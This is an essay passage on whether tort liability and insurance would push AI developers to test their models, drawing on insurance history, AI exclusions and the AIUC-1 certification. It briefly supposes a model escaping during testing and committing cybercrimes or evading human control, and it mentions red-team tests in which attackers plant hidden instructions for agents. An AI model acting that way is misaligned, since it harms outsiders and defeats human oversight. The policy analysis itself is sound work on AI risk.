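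The framework sorts accidents by size and by the earlier distinction between product accidents and accidents to outsiders. For example, a minor harm to a user who follows a chatbot's bad advice is a small product accident, while a model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes is a catastrophic accident to outsiders. Trout finds that insurers can do little to improve safety in small product accidents and can do the most in catastrophes that injure outsiders. This fits research on pollution, in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to make companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to make them more careful.

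His view of product accidents assumes that customers will stop using a dangerous product. A teenager attached to a harmful chatbot may keep using it, so an insurer might have more to correct in such cases than the framework implies.

Catastrophes pose a bigger difficulty because insurers would rather not cover them. In a new market, insurers usually sell small policies and learn from the claims what the risk costs. They can't afford to learn from a claim that might ruin them, so they tend to leave the market instead. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism from their policies or raised their prices. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

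An exclusion can encourage testing. It raises *d* to 1 for the excluded loss, so a company that could afford to pay regains its full incentive to test. In the late 1990s, insurers excluded losses from the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread dates after 1999, and pressed their clients to fix their systems. But companies knew what the Y2K bug was and when it would strike. An exclusion gives less incentive to a company that thinks the disaster will never happen, or that would go bankrupt if it did.

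### Boilers and electrical goods

Insurers had many steam boiler accidents to learn from. In April 1865, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,000 people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut the following year and sold inspections and insurance together. Its inspectors examined boilers inside and out for corrosion and cracks, struck the plates with hammers to find weak spots, and checked the gauges and safety valves. The company spent a large part of its premium income on these inspections.

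An inspector could find many defects before a boiler exploded, and the owner had good reason to allow inspections because an explosion could destroy his factory. But inspection did not end the explosions. One killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, and two years later the state adopted compulsory rules for building boilers.

Electricity brought a new fire hazard. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected wiring for insurers at the Chicago world's fair of 1893. The next year he persuaded insurers to fund a small laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. Manufacturers submitted samples of their wires, switches and other equipment, and engineers checked whether the samples would overheat, catch fire or shock someone. The laboratory published lists of products that passed, and its inspectors later visited factories to check that the goods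 on sale matched the samples.

This is the insurance case closest to systematic pre-release testing, and it came only about 12 years after Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) counts it among the times insurers helped society adopt a new technology safely.

However, the insurers who paid for the laboratory mainly covered buildings, not the manufacturers' liability. Manufacturers wanted their products listed because their customers' insurers, and later many local electrical inspectors, checked for the listing. The equivalent for AI would be a hospital's insurer refusing to cover the hospital's use of an untested model. That could lead a developer to test for bad medical advice, but when a teenager chats with a model at home, no insurer checks whether it was tested.

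### Crash tests

Car insurers also influenced manufacturers through car buyers. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, began crashing new models into a barrier at 40 miles an hour and rating the results. Only about 40% of the car's front hit the barrier, which strained the structure around the driver more than a full-width crash would.

The federal government began publishing crash ratings in 1979, 16 years before the institute started these, although Ben-Shahar and Logue write that the institute rated cars long before the government did, and Trout makes a similar claim. Trout also credits insurers' ratings and their lobbying for airbags with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, but the institute's crash ratings began in 1995, too late to have contributed much.

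The institute tests cars that are already on sale, but a manufacturer that wants a good rating has to run the same crash test while it is still designing the car. The tests have to change because companies design for the ones they know. In 2012 the institute added a crash test involving just the outer quarter of the car's front, and only three of the first 11 luxury cars it tested earned one of the top two grades.

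Insurers could do this because they funded the research together. According to Trout, the institute's backers hold about 80% of the car insurance market, so they collect most of the savings when cars become safer. A small insurer acting alone would have paid for the research while its competitors got most of the benefit.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best example of insurers examining a catastrophic risk. In the 1950s utilities were unwilling to build reactors without insurance, and insurers had no accident record to base a price on. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the operators of large reactors to buy as much cover as private insurers would sell, which was then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the act limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. Congress later replaced the government's share with payments that all reactor operators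 would have to make after a major accident. The limit is now about $16 billion.

Insurers pooled their money to provide the private cover. Their pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers who inspect and rate each plant, and the rating can raise the plant's premium. The ratings agree fairly well with the federal regulator's reports and the industry's safety index, so the higher premiums probably reflect real differences between plants.

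The insurers' prices were also surprisingly accurate. In 1981, researchers calculated that the premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government study at the time had estimated one in 20,000 years. The actual rate proved much closer to the insurers' figure, Trout reports. But premiums include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have thought accidents were less likely than their prices implied.

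It is harder to tell how much safer the insurers made the plants, because federal inspectors were examining them too. Neither group prevented the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. After that accident the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which requires its members to belong to the institute. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how one utility ignored the institute's warnings until the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to two top executives being fired. Serious incidents have since fallen by more than 90%. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but the regulator and the institute have at least as good a claim to it.

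### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance grew after California passed a law in 2002 that required companies to tell people about thefts of their personal data. Victims sued, and insurers offered to cover the cost. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market expand. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and reward companies that adopted them.

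Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that insurers did little to make companies test and would do no better with AI. Companies kept many cyberattacks secret, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A surge of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, began in 2019 and surprised insurers, and many clients' premiums doubled or tripled.

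Insurers also struggled to judge their clients' security. An insurer may ask on a questionnaire whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The company can truthfully answer yes even if it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts. A technical inspection would find the gap, but clients find inspections intrusive, and an insurer that insists on one may lose the sale to a competitor that doesn't. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, which means *s* in the formula is close to zero.

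Insurers have also made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers insurers provide after a breach sometimes stop investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff might obtain the record. This reduces what the insurer has to pay for that breach, but leaves the insurer and its clients less able to prevent the next one.

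Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously and require multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press also credits insurers' caution with making such authentication standard. Cyber insurance is also profitable. In 2017, insurers paid out only 32.4% of premiums, although a single attack, NotPetya, cost them about $3 billion. But insurers can profit by charging enough overall, without knowing which clients are careful. Trout blames the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, but ransomware claims were already surging in 2019, before it began.

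The two sides also disagree about whether AI would be easier to assess. Trout points out that an insurer can test a live AI system cheaply, unlike a nuclear reactor. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to assess than an ordinary computer network. Both may be right, depending on the test. An insurer could run thousands of conversations about self-harm through a chatbot at little cost, but it would need rare specialists and the developer's cooperation to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

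### What separates the cases

Whether insurers make companies test seems to depend on four conditions: whether insurers have data on losses, whether the hazard stays the same long enough for them to learn about it, whether one insurer or a pool gets most of the benefit of prevention, and whether the law requires insurance.

| Case | Loss data at the start | Hazard | Who did the testing or inspecting | Compulsory cover |
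|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers, from 1866 | Many explosions | Stable | A specialist insurer | No |
| Electrical goods, from 1894 | Growing number of fires | Fairly stable | A jointly funded laboratory | No |
| Car crash tests, from 1995 | Abundant | Stable | A jointly funded institute | For drivers in most states, not for car makers |
| Nuclear power, from 1957 | Almost none | Fairly stable | A pool of insurers | Yes |
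| Cyber insurance, from about 2000 | Poor | Changes constantly | Competing insurers, mostly by questionnaire | No |

Cyber insurance met none of the four conditions. Five well-known cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but compulsion may make up for missing data. Boiler insurers had enough claims to see that inspections would pay for themselves, while nuclear insurers had almost no claims, and Congress had to pass a law to establish the market.

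Workers' compensation combined good data with mandatory insurance for most employers. In the 1910s, states began making employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout, who credits insurers' inspectors and engineers. Machinery also improved in those years, so insurers weren't responsible for the whole decline, but the no-fault rule probably helped. When an employer has to pay regardless of fault, its insurer gains little by hiring lawyers to show that the employer was careful, and more by preventing injuries.

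American AI developers face a mixture of negligence and strict liability, which makes pooling riskier than it was for nuclear power. Under negligence, one developer's new test can raise the standard for its competitors, as radios did for tugs. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would pay for the resulting judgments. Trout warns that such an insurer might hold every client to the industry's usual standard but discourage any of them from raising it.

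The chatbot lawsuits are starting to give insurers loss data for consumer-harm testing. But the hazard changes much faster, because developers replace their models every few months, and a claim over GPT-4o is of little help in predicting losses from its successors. Insurers could still require developers to test every new model on a standard set of conversations, much as Underwriters Laboratories tested each new switch.

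Dangerous capability evaluations are in roughly the same position as nuclear inspections before 1957. There is no loss data, and the potential losses are larger than a developer could pay. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), CSIS, a Washington research organization, describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal" from AI. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues for compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their judgment of a developer's safety. But legislators would need a reason to require insurance against AI catastrophes. In the 1950s it was widely known that a reactor could release radiation, and the utilities were asking for insurance. Without the concerns about AI safety that led developers to test voluntarily, legislators might have seen no reason to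 act until a catastrophe happened.

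## What have insurers asked of AI developers so far?

Insurers seem to have asked very little of frontier developers. As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of an insurer requiring a frontier developer to test a model, though such a requirement may exist because insurance contracts are private. The main publicly known step insurers have taken is to get permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A few sell policies that depend on tests, mostly to businesses that use AI.

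### How ordinary policies treat AI

Insurers wrote most business policies without AI in mind, but several kinds might cover a claim over a chatbot. General liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage to other people, as well as "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers a technology company's professional mistakes, such as selling software that fails and costs a customer money. Cyber insurance covers data breaches and other attacks on computer systems.

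If a family says a badly designed chatbot contributed to a death, the developer would probably turn first to its general liability insurer. Errors and omissions insurance is a better fit if a bank complains that the chatbot invented account balances. The law firm Fenwick's guide *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim rather than the technology, so the wording of a complaint can determine which policy pays. Sometimes no policy pays. For example, errors and omissions policies often exclude bodily injury, and a general liability insurer might argue that a chatbot's advice was a professional service that its policy doesn't cover.

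Insurers use the term "silent AI" for cover that applies to a loss involving AI only because no clause excludes it. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which found in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Such cover weakens developers' incentive to test their models, and insurers set no safety requirements to offset this moral hazard.

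### The exclusions of January 2026

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk. Three ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) includes Verisk's description of them.

| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes if they arise from generative AI |
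|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms are optional, so an insurer can add one to some clients' policies and not others. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, they define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. Under this definition, a shop that uses a chatbot to answer delivery questions would lose little cover, while a frontier developer would lose nearly all its cover for injuries caused by its main product. If CG 40 48 were the only one of these forms in its policy, the developer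 would still have cover for a suit over a suicide but not for a defamation suit.

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for errors and omissions policies and for policies that protect a company's directors and officers. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's unproven allegation might be enough to remove coverage. But Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* points out that courts generally read exclusions narrowly and in the policyholder's favor. Courts have not yet settled how far these AI exclusions reach.

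Nobody has published a reliable count of the policies that now contain an exclusion. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, reports that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Approval allows insurers to use an exclusion but doesn't require them to. AIG, for example, filed for one but said it had no current plans to use it. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

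Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, expects insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly but sees why some might hesitate. Nearly every business now uses AI, so an insurer that excludes it may lose clients to one that charges extra to cover it. George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but his company, Testudo, sells replacement cover. That July, ISO was already drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

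An exclusion spares the insurer from estimating what AI losses will cost. CSIS illustrates how hard that would be with two examples. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over false information from its chatbot, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit. With so few cases, and such different amounts, an insurer can hardly say what a typical claim costs. It also cannot easily see which models a client uses or how carefully the client uses them.

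### What OpenAI and Anthropic carry

OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Dey (2025). One of the newspaper's sources said the amount was significantly lower, but all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the company's possible losses from lawsuits. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker OpenAI used, said that insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

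OpenAI had considered self-insurance, setting aside investors' money to pay claims. It had also discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the client it insures. A captive can buy some protection from outside insurers, but the developer still bears the rest of the loss, and the captive adds no independent judge of whether a model is safe. Trout wants a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, and would not let them meet that requirement with a pure captive.

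Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm AI incidents could cause. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement and that insuring the company's directors and officers was becoming more expensive. Some of Anthropic's indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses, had no upper limit.

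Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the warning is weak evidence that any insurer refused to cover Anthropic. The shortfall on the copyright settlement is better evidence because it was an actual loss.

No insurer is known to have demanded tests, perhaps partly because a large developer can do without the insurance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. If an insurer offered such a company a $300 million policy on condition that it delay each model for outside tests, the company could decline the policy.

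Business customers often refuse to deal with an uninsured supplier, which could give insurers some leverage. But customers have only a few frontier developers to choose from, and CSIS reports that even large customers accept terms from these developers that they would reject from other suppliers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A hospital that pays OpenAI $1 million a year and loses $20 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $1 million, unless an exception applied. The hospital or its insurer would bear the other $19 million, so the hospital's insurer has more reason than OpenAI's to ask how well the model works.

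Anthropic tests its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company may delay or withhold a model if evaluations show that it needs more testing. In the filing, Anthropic presents this as its own choice and warns investors that it could hurt the company's competitive position.

### Policies that do require tests

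The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, has gone furthest in tying insurance to tests. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The standard has 51 requirements in six areas, according to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that helped develop it and is certified under it. An agent has to meet only the requirements that apply to what it can do.

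Certification combines an audit of documents with tests of the agent. The company agrees with the assessors on what they will examine, then gathers evidence about its policies and technical controls. BSI, the British standards body, audits the controls. Testers try to make the agent invent facts, use its tools unsafely or obey an attacker's hidden instructions, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The company must address the weaknesses they find before it is certified.

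ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, many of them modeled on real incidents. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, the company says the results led insurers to offer a policy that covers agents its customers deploy. This is the clearest known case of AI insurance depending on a test. However, the account comes from a company that was advertising its certificate, and it does not show whether the insurers would have refused to offer the policy without the certificate.

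The certificate mainly concerns a particular agent and the business that runs it. Mancini, who leads safety at ElevenLabs, describes a customer that took four weeks to certify an agent that answers questions about property. Such an agent typically runs on another company's language model. If it gives bad answers, its owner can rewrite its instructions, add a filter or switch to another model, and the developer of the original model may never hear about the problem. Testing the agent on property questions also wouldn't show whether the same model makes a lonely teenager dependent on it after months of conversation.

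AIUC-1 includes an area for harm to society, which an unsigned wiki page, *AIUC-1*, describes as covering catastrophic misuse and threats to national security. That would bring the standard closer to dangerous capability evaluations, although an agent that refuses dangerous requests may still run on a model with dangerous abilities.

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. The company and its client agree on a level of performance, such as an accuracy or error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system later does worse. In one case, it evaluated a tool for screening mortgage applications before insuring its performance. Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, also covers AI that performs badly or invents facts. It first assesses the system to set a standard for measuring later failures. Both companies do test AI systems,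 but mainly to check that a product works as promised. As with Microsoft's security program, customers would probably have demanded much of this testing anyway.

Not every specialist insurer requires tests. Testudo covers businesses that use generative AI, including for bodily injury, but it promised no "invasive, time-consuming audits" and planned not to insure the models' developers. Since 2024, AXA XL has offered cover to companies that build or run their own generative models. The policy covers risks such as tampering with training data. CSIS points out that insurers can check these companies more easily than businesses that use someone else's model, but there is no sign that AXA XL has used this advantage to make a frontier developer test its models.

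These policies are also too small to matter much to OpenAI or Anthropic. Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage per client and AIUC up to $50 million.

It is unclear how much of this market would exist without AI safety research. Insurers wrote their exclusions in response to ordinary lawsuits over copyright, privacy and injury, and Munich Re's product predates the current concern about frontier models, so both would probably exist anyway. It is less certain that AIUC would. Two organizations concerned with AI risks, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, supported Trout's own research on insurance.

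### Cover for a catastrophe

None of these products comes close to covering a catastrophe. In its filing, Anthropic acknowledges that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. The company also warns that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident.

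Capacity is a problem because thousands of businesses use the same few models. Insurers normally rely on their clients' accidents happening at different times, so that premiums from clients who have no accident cover the losses of those who do. Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS doubts that lawmakers could simply copy the nuclear insurance system, because a reactor accident happens at one known site, whereas a faulty model could cause losses in every industry at once.

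Insurers also lack expertise. The insurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, because developers restrict access to the most capable ones and the models already score near the maximum on many public benchmarks. An insurer could learn more from a developer's own dangerous capability evaluations, but it would not have those if developers did not test voluntarily.

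### What happens when insurers refuse

An exclusion leaves the developer to pay for its own losses, which restores the developer's incentive to test. The size of this effect depends on the size of the loss.

The exclusions matter most for losses small enough to insure, such as damages in a single suit over a death. The earlier test, for example, costs $55 million and has a 50% chance of catching a defect. If the developer has a $300 million policy with no deductible and no discount for testing, and the defect would cause $200 million of harm, an exclusion raises the developer's expected savings from the test from nothing to $100 million. If the defect would cause $1.5 billion of harm, the developer would have to pay $1.2 billion even with the policy, so the test would already save it an expected $600 million.

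This does not justify raising the 54% forecast for consumer-harm testing, which already assumes that developers would bear the cost of the damages they owe. Generous insurance that didn't require tests would have been a reason to lower the forecast, but the exclusions and low limits mostly remove that concern.

An insurer's refusal of coverage does much less to encourage dangerous capability evaluations, because a catastrophe could leave the developer unable to pay the damages it owed. If a model caused $300 billion of harm, Anthropic's $131 billion would cover less than half, even if the company had no other bills.

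## Would testing driven by law have looked for catastrophic capabilities?

Testing driven by law would mostly not have looked for catastrophic capabilities. Lawsuits and consumer authorities give a developer good reasons to find out whether its chatbot harms users, but much weaker ones to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Developers might have done some testing for cyberattack capabilities anyway, because they sell models that write code to customers who worry about security. Legal scholars have proposed ways to make liability cover catastrophes, but the most powerful would probably need new legislation.

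### What a test is worth to the company that pays for it

Suppose the release of a model carries a 0.1% chance of $5 trillion in harm, and a test would let the developer halve that chance. Expected harm falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, so the test is worth $2.5 billion to society. The developer, however, cannot lose more than it has. If bankruptcy would cost its owners $500 billion, counting the value of their shares as well as the company's cash, the test saves them 0.05% of that, or $250 million. If victims could prove liability only one time in five, the test is worth just $50 million to the company. In general, its value to the company is

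*V* = *r* × *A* × *c*

where *r* is the reduction in the probability of disaster, *A* is the harm or what the company has to lose, whichever is smaller, and *c* is the chance that a court would hold the company liable.

The test in the earlier example cost $55 million, mostly because of delay. A developer that couldn't pay for all the damage would still run the test if it were certain to be held liable, since the test would be worth $250 million to it. A developer that could pay in full but had only a one-in-five chance of being held liable would also run it, since the test would be worth $500 million. The value falls slightly below the cost, to $50 million, only when both problems apply.

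The calculation also assumes that executives believe the risk is 0.1%. If they put it at 0.01% before testing, the test would seem worth only $5 million. Trout expects the most successful developers to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, a form of the winner's curse. Executives also stay in their jobs for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter. An executive who approves ten releases without the test, each with a 0.1% risk, has a 99% chance of seeing no disaster, while the revenue from releasing early arrives within months.

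### Could the largest developers pay?

In 2024 Trout thought developers were judgment-proof to some extent, but a year later he was surprised to find little evidence of this for the largest ones. He asked whether each company could survive a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could easily survive it. Many of the start-ups might not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic he thought the answer depended largely on whether investors would put in more money. Anthropic's cash alone is now more than six times the $20 billion.

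Liability could therefore work reasonably well for disasters of this size. Suppose a release carried a 1% chance of a $20 billion cyberattack and a test would halve that chance. The test would be worth $100 million to society. It would be worth the same to a company certain to be held liable, so the company would pay $55 million for it. If the chance of being held liable were one in five, the test would be worth only $20 million to the company, which would skip it. Whether a rich developer would test for a $20 billion disaster therefore depends on how likely victims are to prove their case.

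Trout's finding does not extend to a $5 trillion disaster, which is 250 times as large as the liability he considered. He also doubts that money matters most. He does not expect that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He thinks the race for market share distorts their decisions at least as much. If he is right, the threat of damages may do little to influence even developers that could pay.

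The choice of legal rule makes some difference. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) argues that negligence handles possible bankruptcy better than strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer worth less than $1 trillion loses everything whether its model causes $1 trillion of damage or $5 trillion, so it gains nothing by choosing the safer way to release the model. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care may owe nothing, so its lawyers can tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection against bankruptcy.

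Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause a $200 billion disaster. If it spends $10 million on basic safety, the chance of disaster is 1%. Spending $50 million reduces the chance to 0.5%, and spending $200 million reduces it to 0.1%. He concludes that negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the two more expensive options.

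His figures support this for the middle program but not for the best one. Hand's formula sets reasonable care at the $200 million program, since its last $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. But a developer with $5 billion would still choose the basic program, as it would under strict liability, because spending $10 million and expecting to lose 1% of its $5 billion costs it only $60 million in total. Negligence helps only if the court would accept the middle program as reasonable care, since the developer could then spend $50 million and owe nothing. A developer with $200 billion to lose would choose the best program, because basic safety would expose it to an expected loss of $2 billion.

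Liability can even make a developer more reckless. Once the developer faces claims it cannot pay, causing further harm costs it nothing more, so it may rush development in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### When a criminal uses the model

Existing law covers large-scale harm, at least in principle. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, analyzes developers' liability both for such harm caused by a model itself and for harm caused by someone using it. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and it covers any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury. A developer could be negligent in failing to protect a model from theft, in using a dangerous model inside the company, or in giving one to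 careless people. Product liability would not cover many of these cases because nobody bought anything.

Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to claim, as some people in the AI industry do, that developers should never pay for misuse of a general-purpose model, but he also expects courts to limit this liability. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check whether their customers have valid licenses. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and he finds it highly implausible that the developer should pay simply for having released the model. He suggests that judges may often have to dismiss misuse claims early to protect such useful abilities. A model that can carry out a major cyberattack by itself calls for much more caution than a programming tutor, but many abilities fall between the two.

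A victim who gets past this point still has to prove causation. If the attacker used the model through the developer's own service, the developer may have a record of it. But if the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the attacker could have run a private copy without leaving such a record. A developer that cared only about damages might therefore prefer to publish the weights, even though that is riskier. The victim must also show that the missing test would have revealed the ability and that the developer would then have acted.

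Courts sometimes relax these requirements when a defendant has been clearly careless. In a 1962 case, a ship's crewman was last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was gone, and the captain chose not to search for him. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court still made the defendant pay full damages. In 1998 Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. The family of someone killed with a biological weapon could use the same argument against a developer that had skipped testing its model for weapons capabilities.

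This is a good argument that *c* could be higher than one in five, but it depends on first showing that the developer was negligent to skip the test. That is easiest to show when other developers run the test, and without voluntary testing none of them would have run it.

Insurance adds little reason to test for catastrophic capabilities. Trout writes that "insurers will never replace the police", since attackers cannot insure their own crimes. A developer could in principle insure against its own carelessness in making an attack possible. But Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the things capability tests look for.

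### No victims and no precedents

Nobody can sue over a skipped test for weapons capabilities until someone is hurt, and consumer authorities would have little evidence to act on without the test. After an attack, the victims would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the attack. They could point to ordinary hacking, or to the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The developer could reply that these show only that such crimes happen, not that a language model makes them easier. A general-purpose model can also be misused in many ways, and Ramakrishnan thinks its developer will find them much harder to anticipate than the maker of a specialized system would. Today a plaintiff could answer by citing the developers' own safety policies, but those would not exist in the counterfactual.

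Developers' incentive not to know is also strongest for these dangers. Ramakrishnan points out that regulators in other hazardous industries can offset this incentive by requiring tests or disclosure, but AI has no comparable regulator. He is especially worried because society relies on developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands well, such as models that help with biological weapons or evade human control. In a 2024 newspaper article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he had concluded that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and that developers should have a legal duty to investigate the risks they create.

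### Weil's case for liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the most developed case that tort law could cover catastrophes. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gave tort law a secondary role. Weil replied that it should be central because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) accepts that most of the expected harm lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore wants courts to act earlier, when the same danger causes a smaller accident, by making the developer pay for the harm it did plus punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened.

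In the $5 trillion example, the developer could pay at most $500 billion. That leaves $4.5 trillion unpaid, and at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the expected unpaid damages are $4.5 billion. Suppose the release also carries a 5% chance of a near miss, such as an attack that the police stop after $100 million of damage. Punitive damages of $90 billion for the near miss would cost the developer the same $4.5 billion in expectation. If the test halves the chances of a near miss and of a catastrophe, it saves the developer $2.25 billion in expected punitive damages plus the original $250 million. The total is $2.5 billion, which equals the test's value to society. Executives may also take a 5% risk much more seriously than a 0.1% risk.

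Weil also wants strict liability for the most advanced AI, under the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which covers uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone is careful. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development with blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites a neighbor, its owner must pay, however careful the owner was. Under this rule, someone harmed by AI would not have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken.

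His third proposal is compulsory insurance. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the 2024 article, explains that the amount of insurance needed to release a model would increase with its measured dangerous capabilities. Somebody would have to measure them, so this proposal leads most directly to dangerous capability evaluations.

The punitive damages work only if near misses are common enough. If the chance of one were 0.5%, the award would have to be $900 billion, more than the developer has. In this example, near misses have to be at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe for the method to work fully. In an online discussion of his summary, Weil conceded that the method "wouldn't work very well" if near misses are rare, or if the people in charge expect them to be. He also warned that developers might learn to prevent near misses without making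 a catastrophe much less likely. To counter this, he would base the award largely on how much the precautions against a near miss would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would apply the dynamite rule to AI developers. Courts generally apply it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In a 1985 case against a gun maker, Oregon's supreme court held that the danger must come from the activity itself, not from improper use. The American Law Institute's latest statement of the rule excludes activities in common use, and more and more developers will be able to build models with dangerous abilities.

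He also thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. Weil maintains that a court cannot find a developer negligent just for building or releasing a model that nobody knows how to make safe. But in 2014 Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By that reasoning, a developer might already be liable under existing law for releasing a model too dangerous for the public, and it would need tests to know whether its model was that dangerous.

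### Which proposals need new law

Courts could extend existing strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI without a new statute, so it belongs in the counterfactual. But someone would first have to convince judges that advanced AI is abnormally dangerous, and much of the evidence for this comes from research that would not exist in the counterfactual. Courts also could not announce the rule until a suitable case reached them, perhaps after the first disaster.

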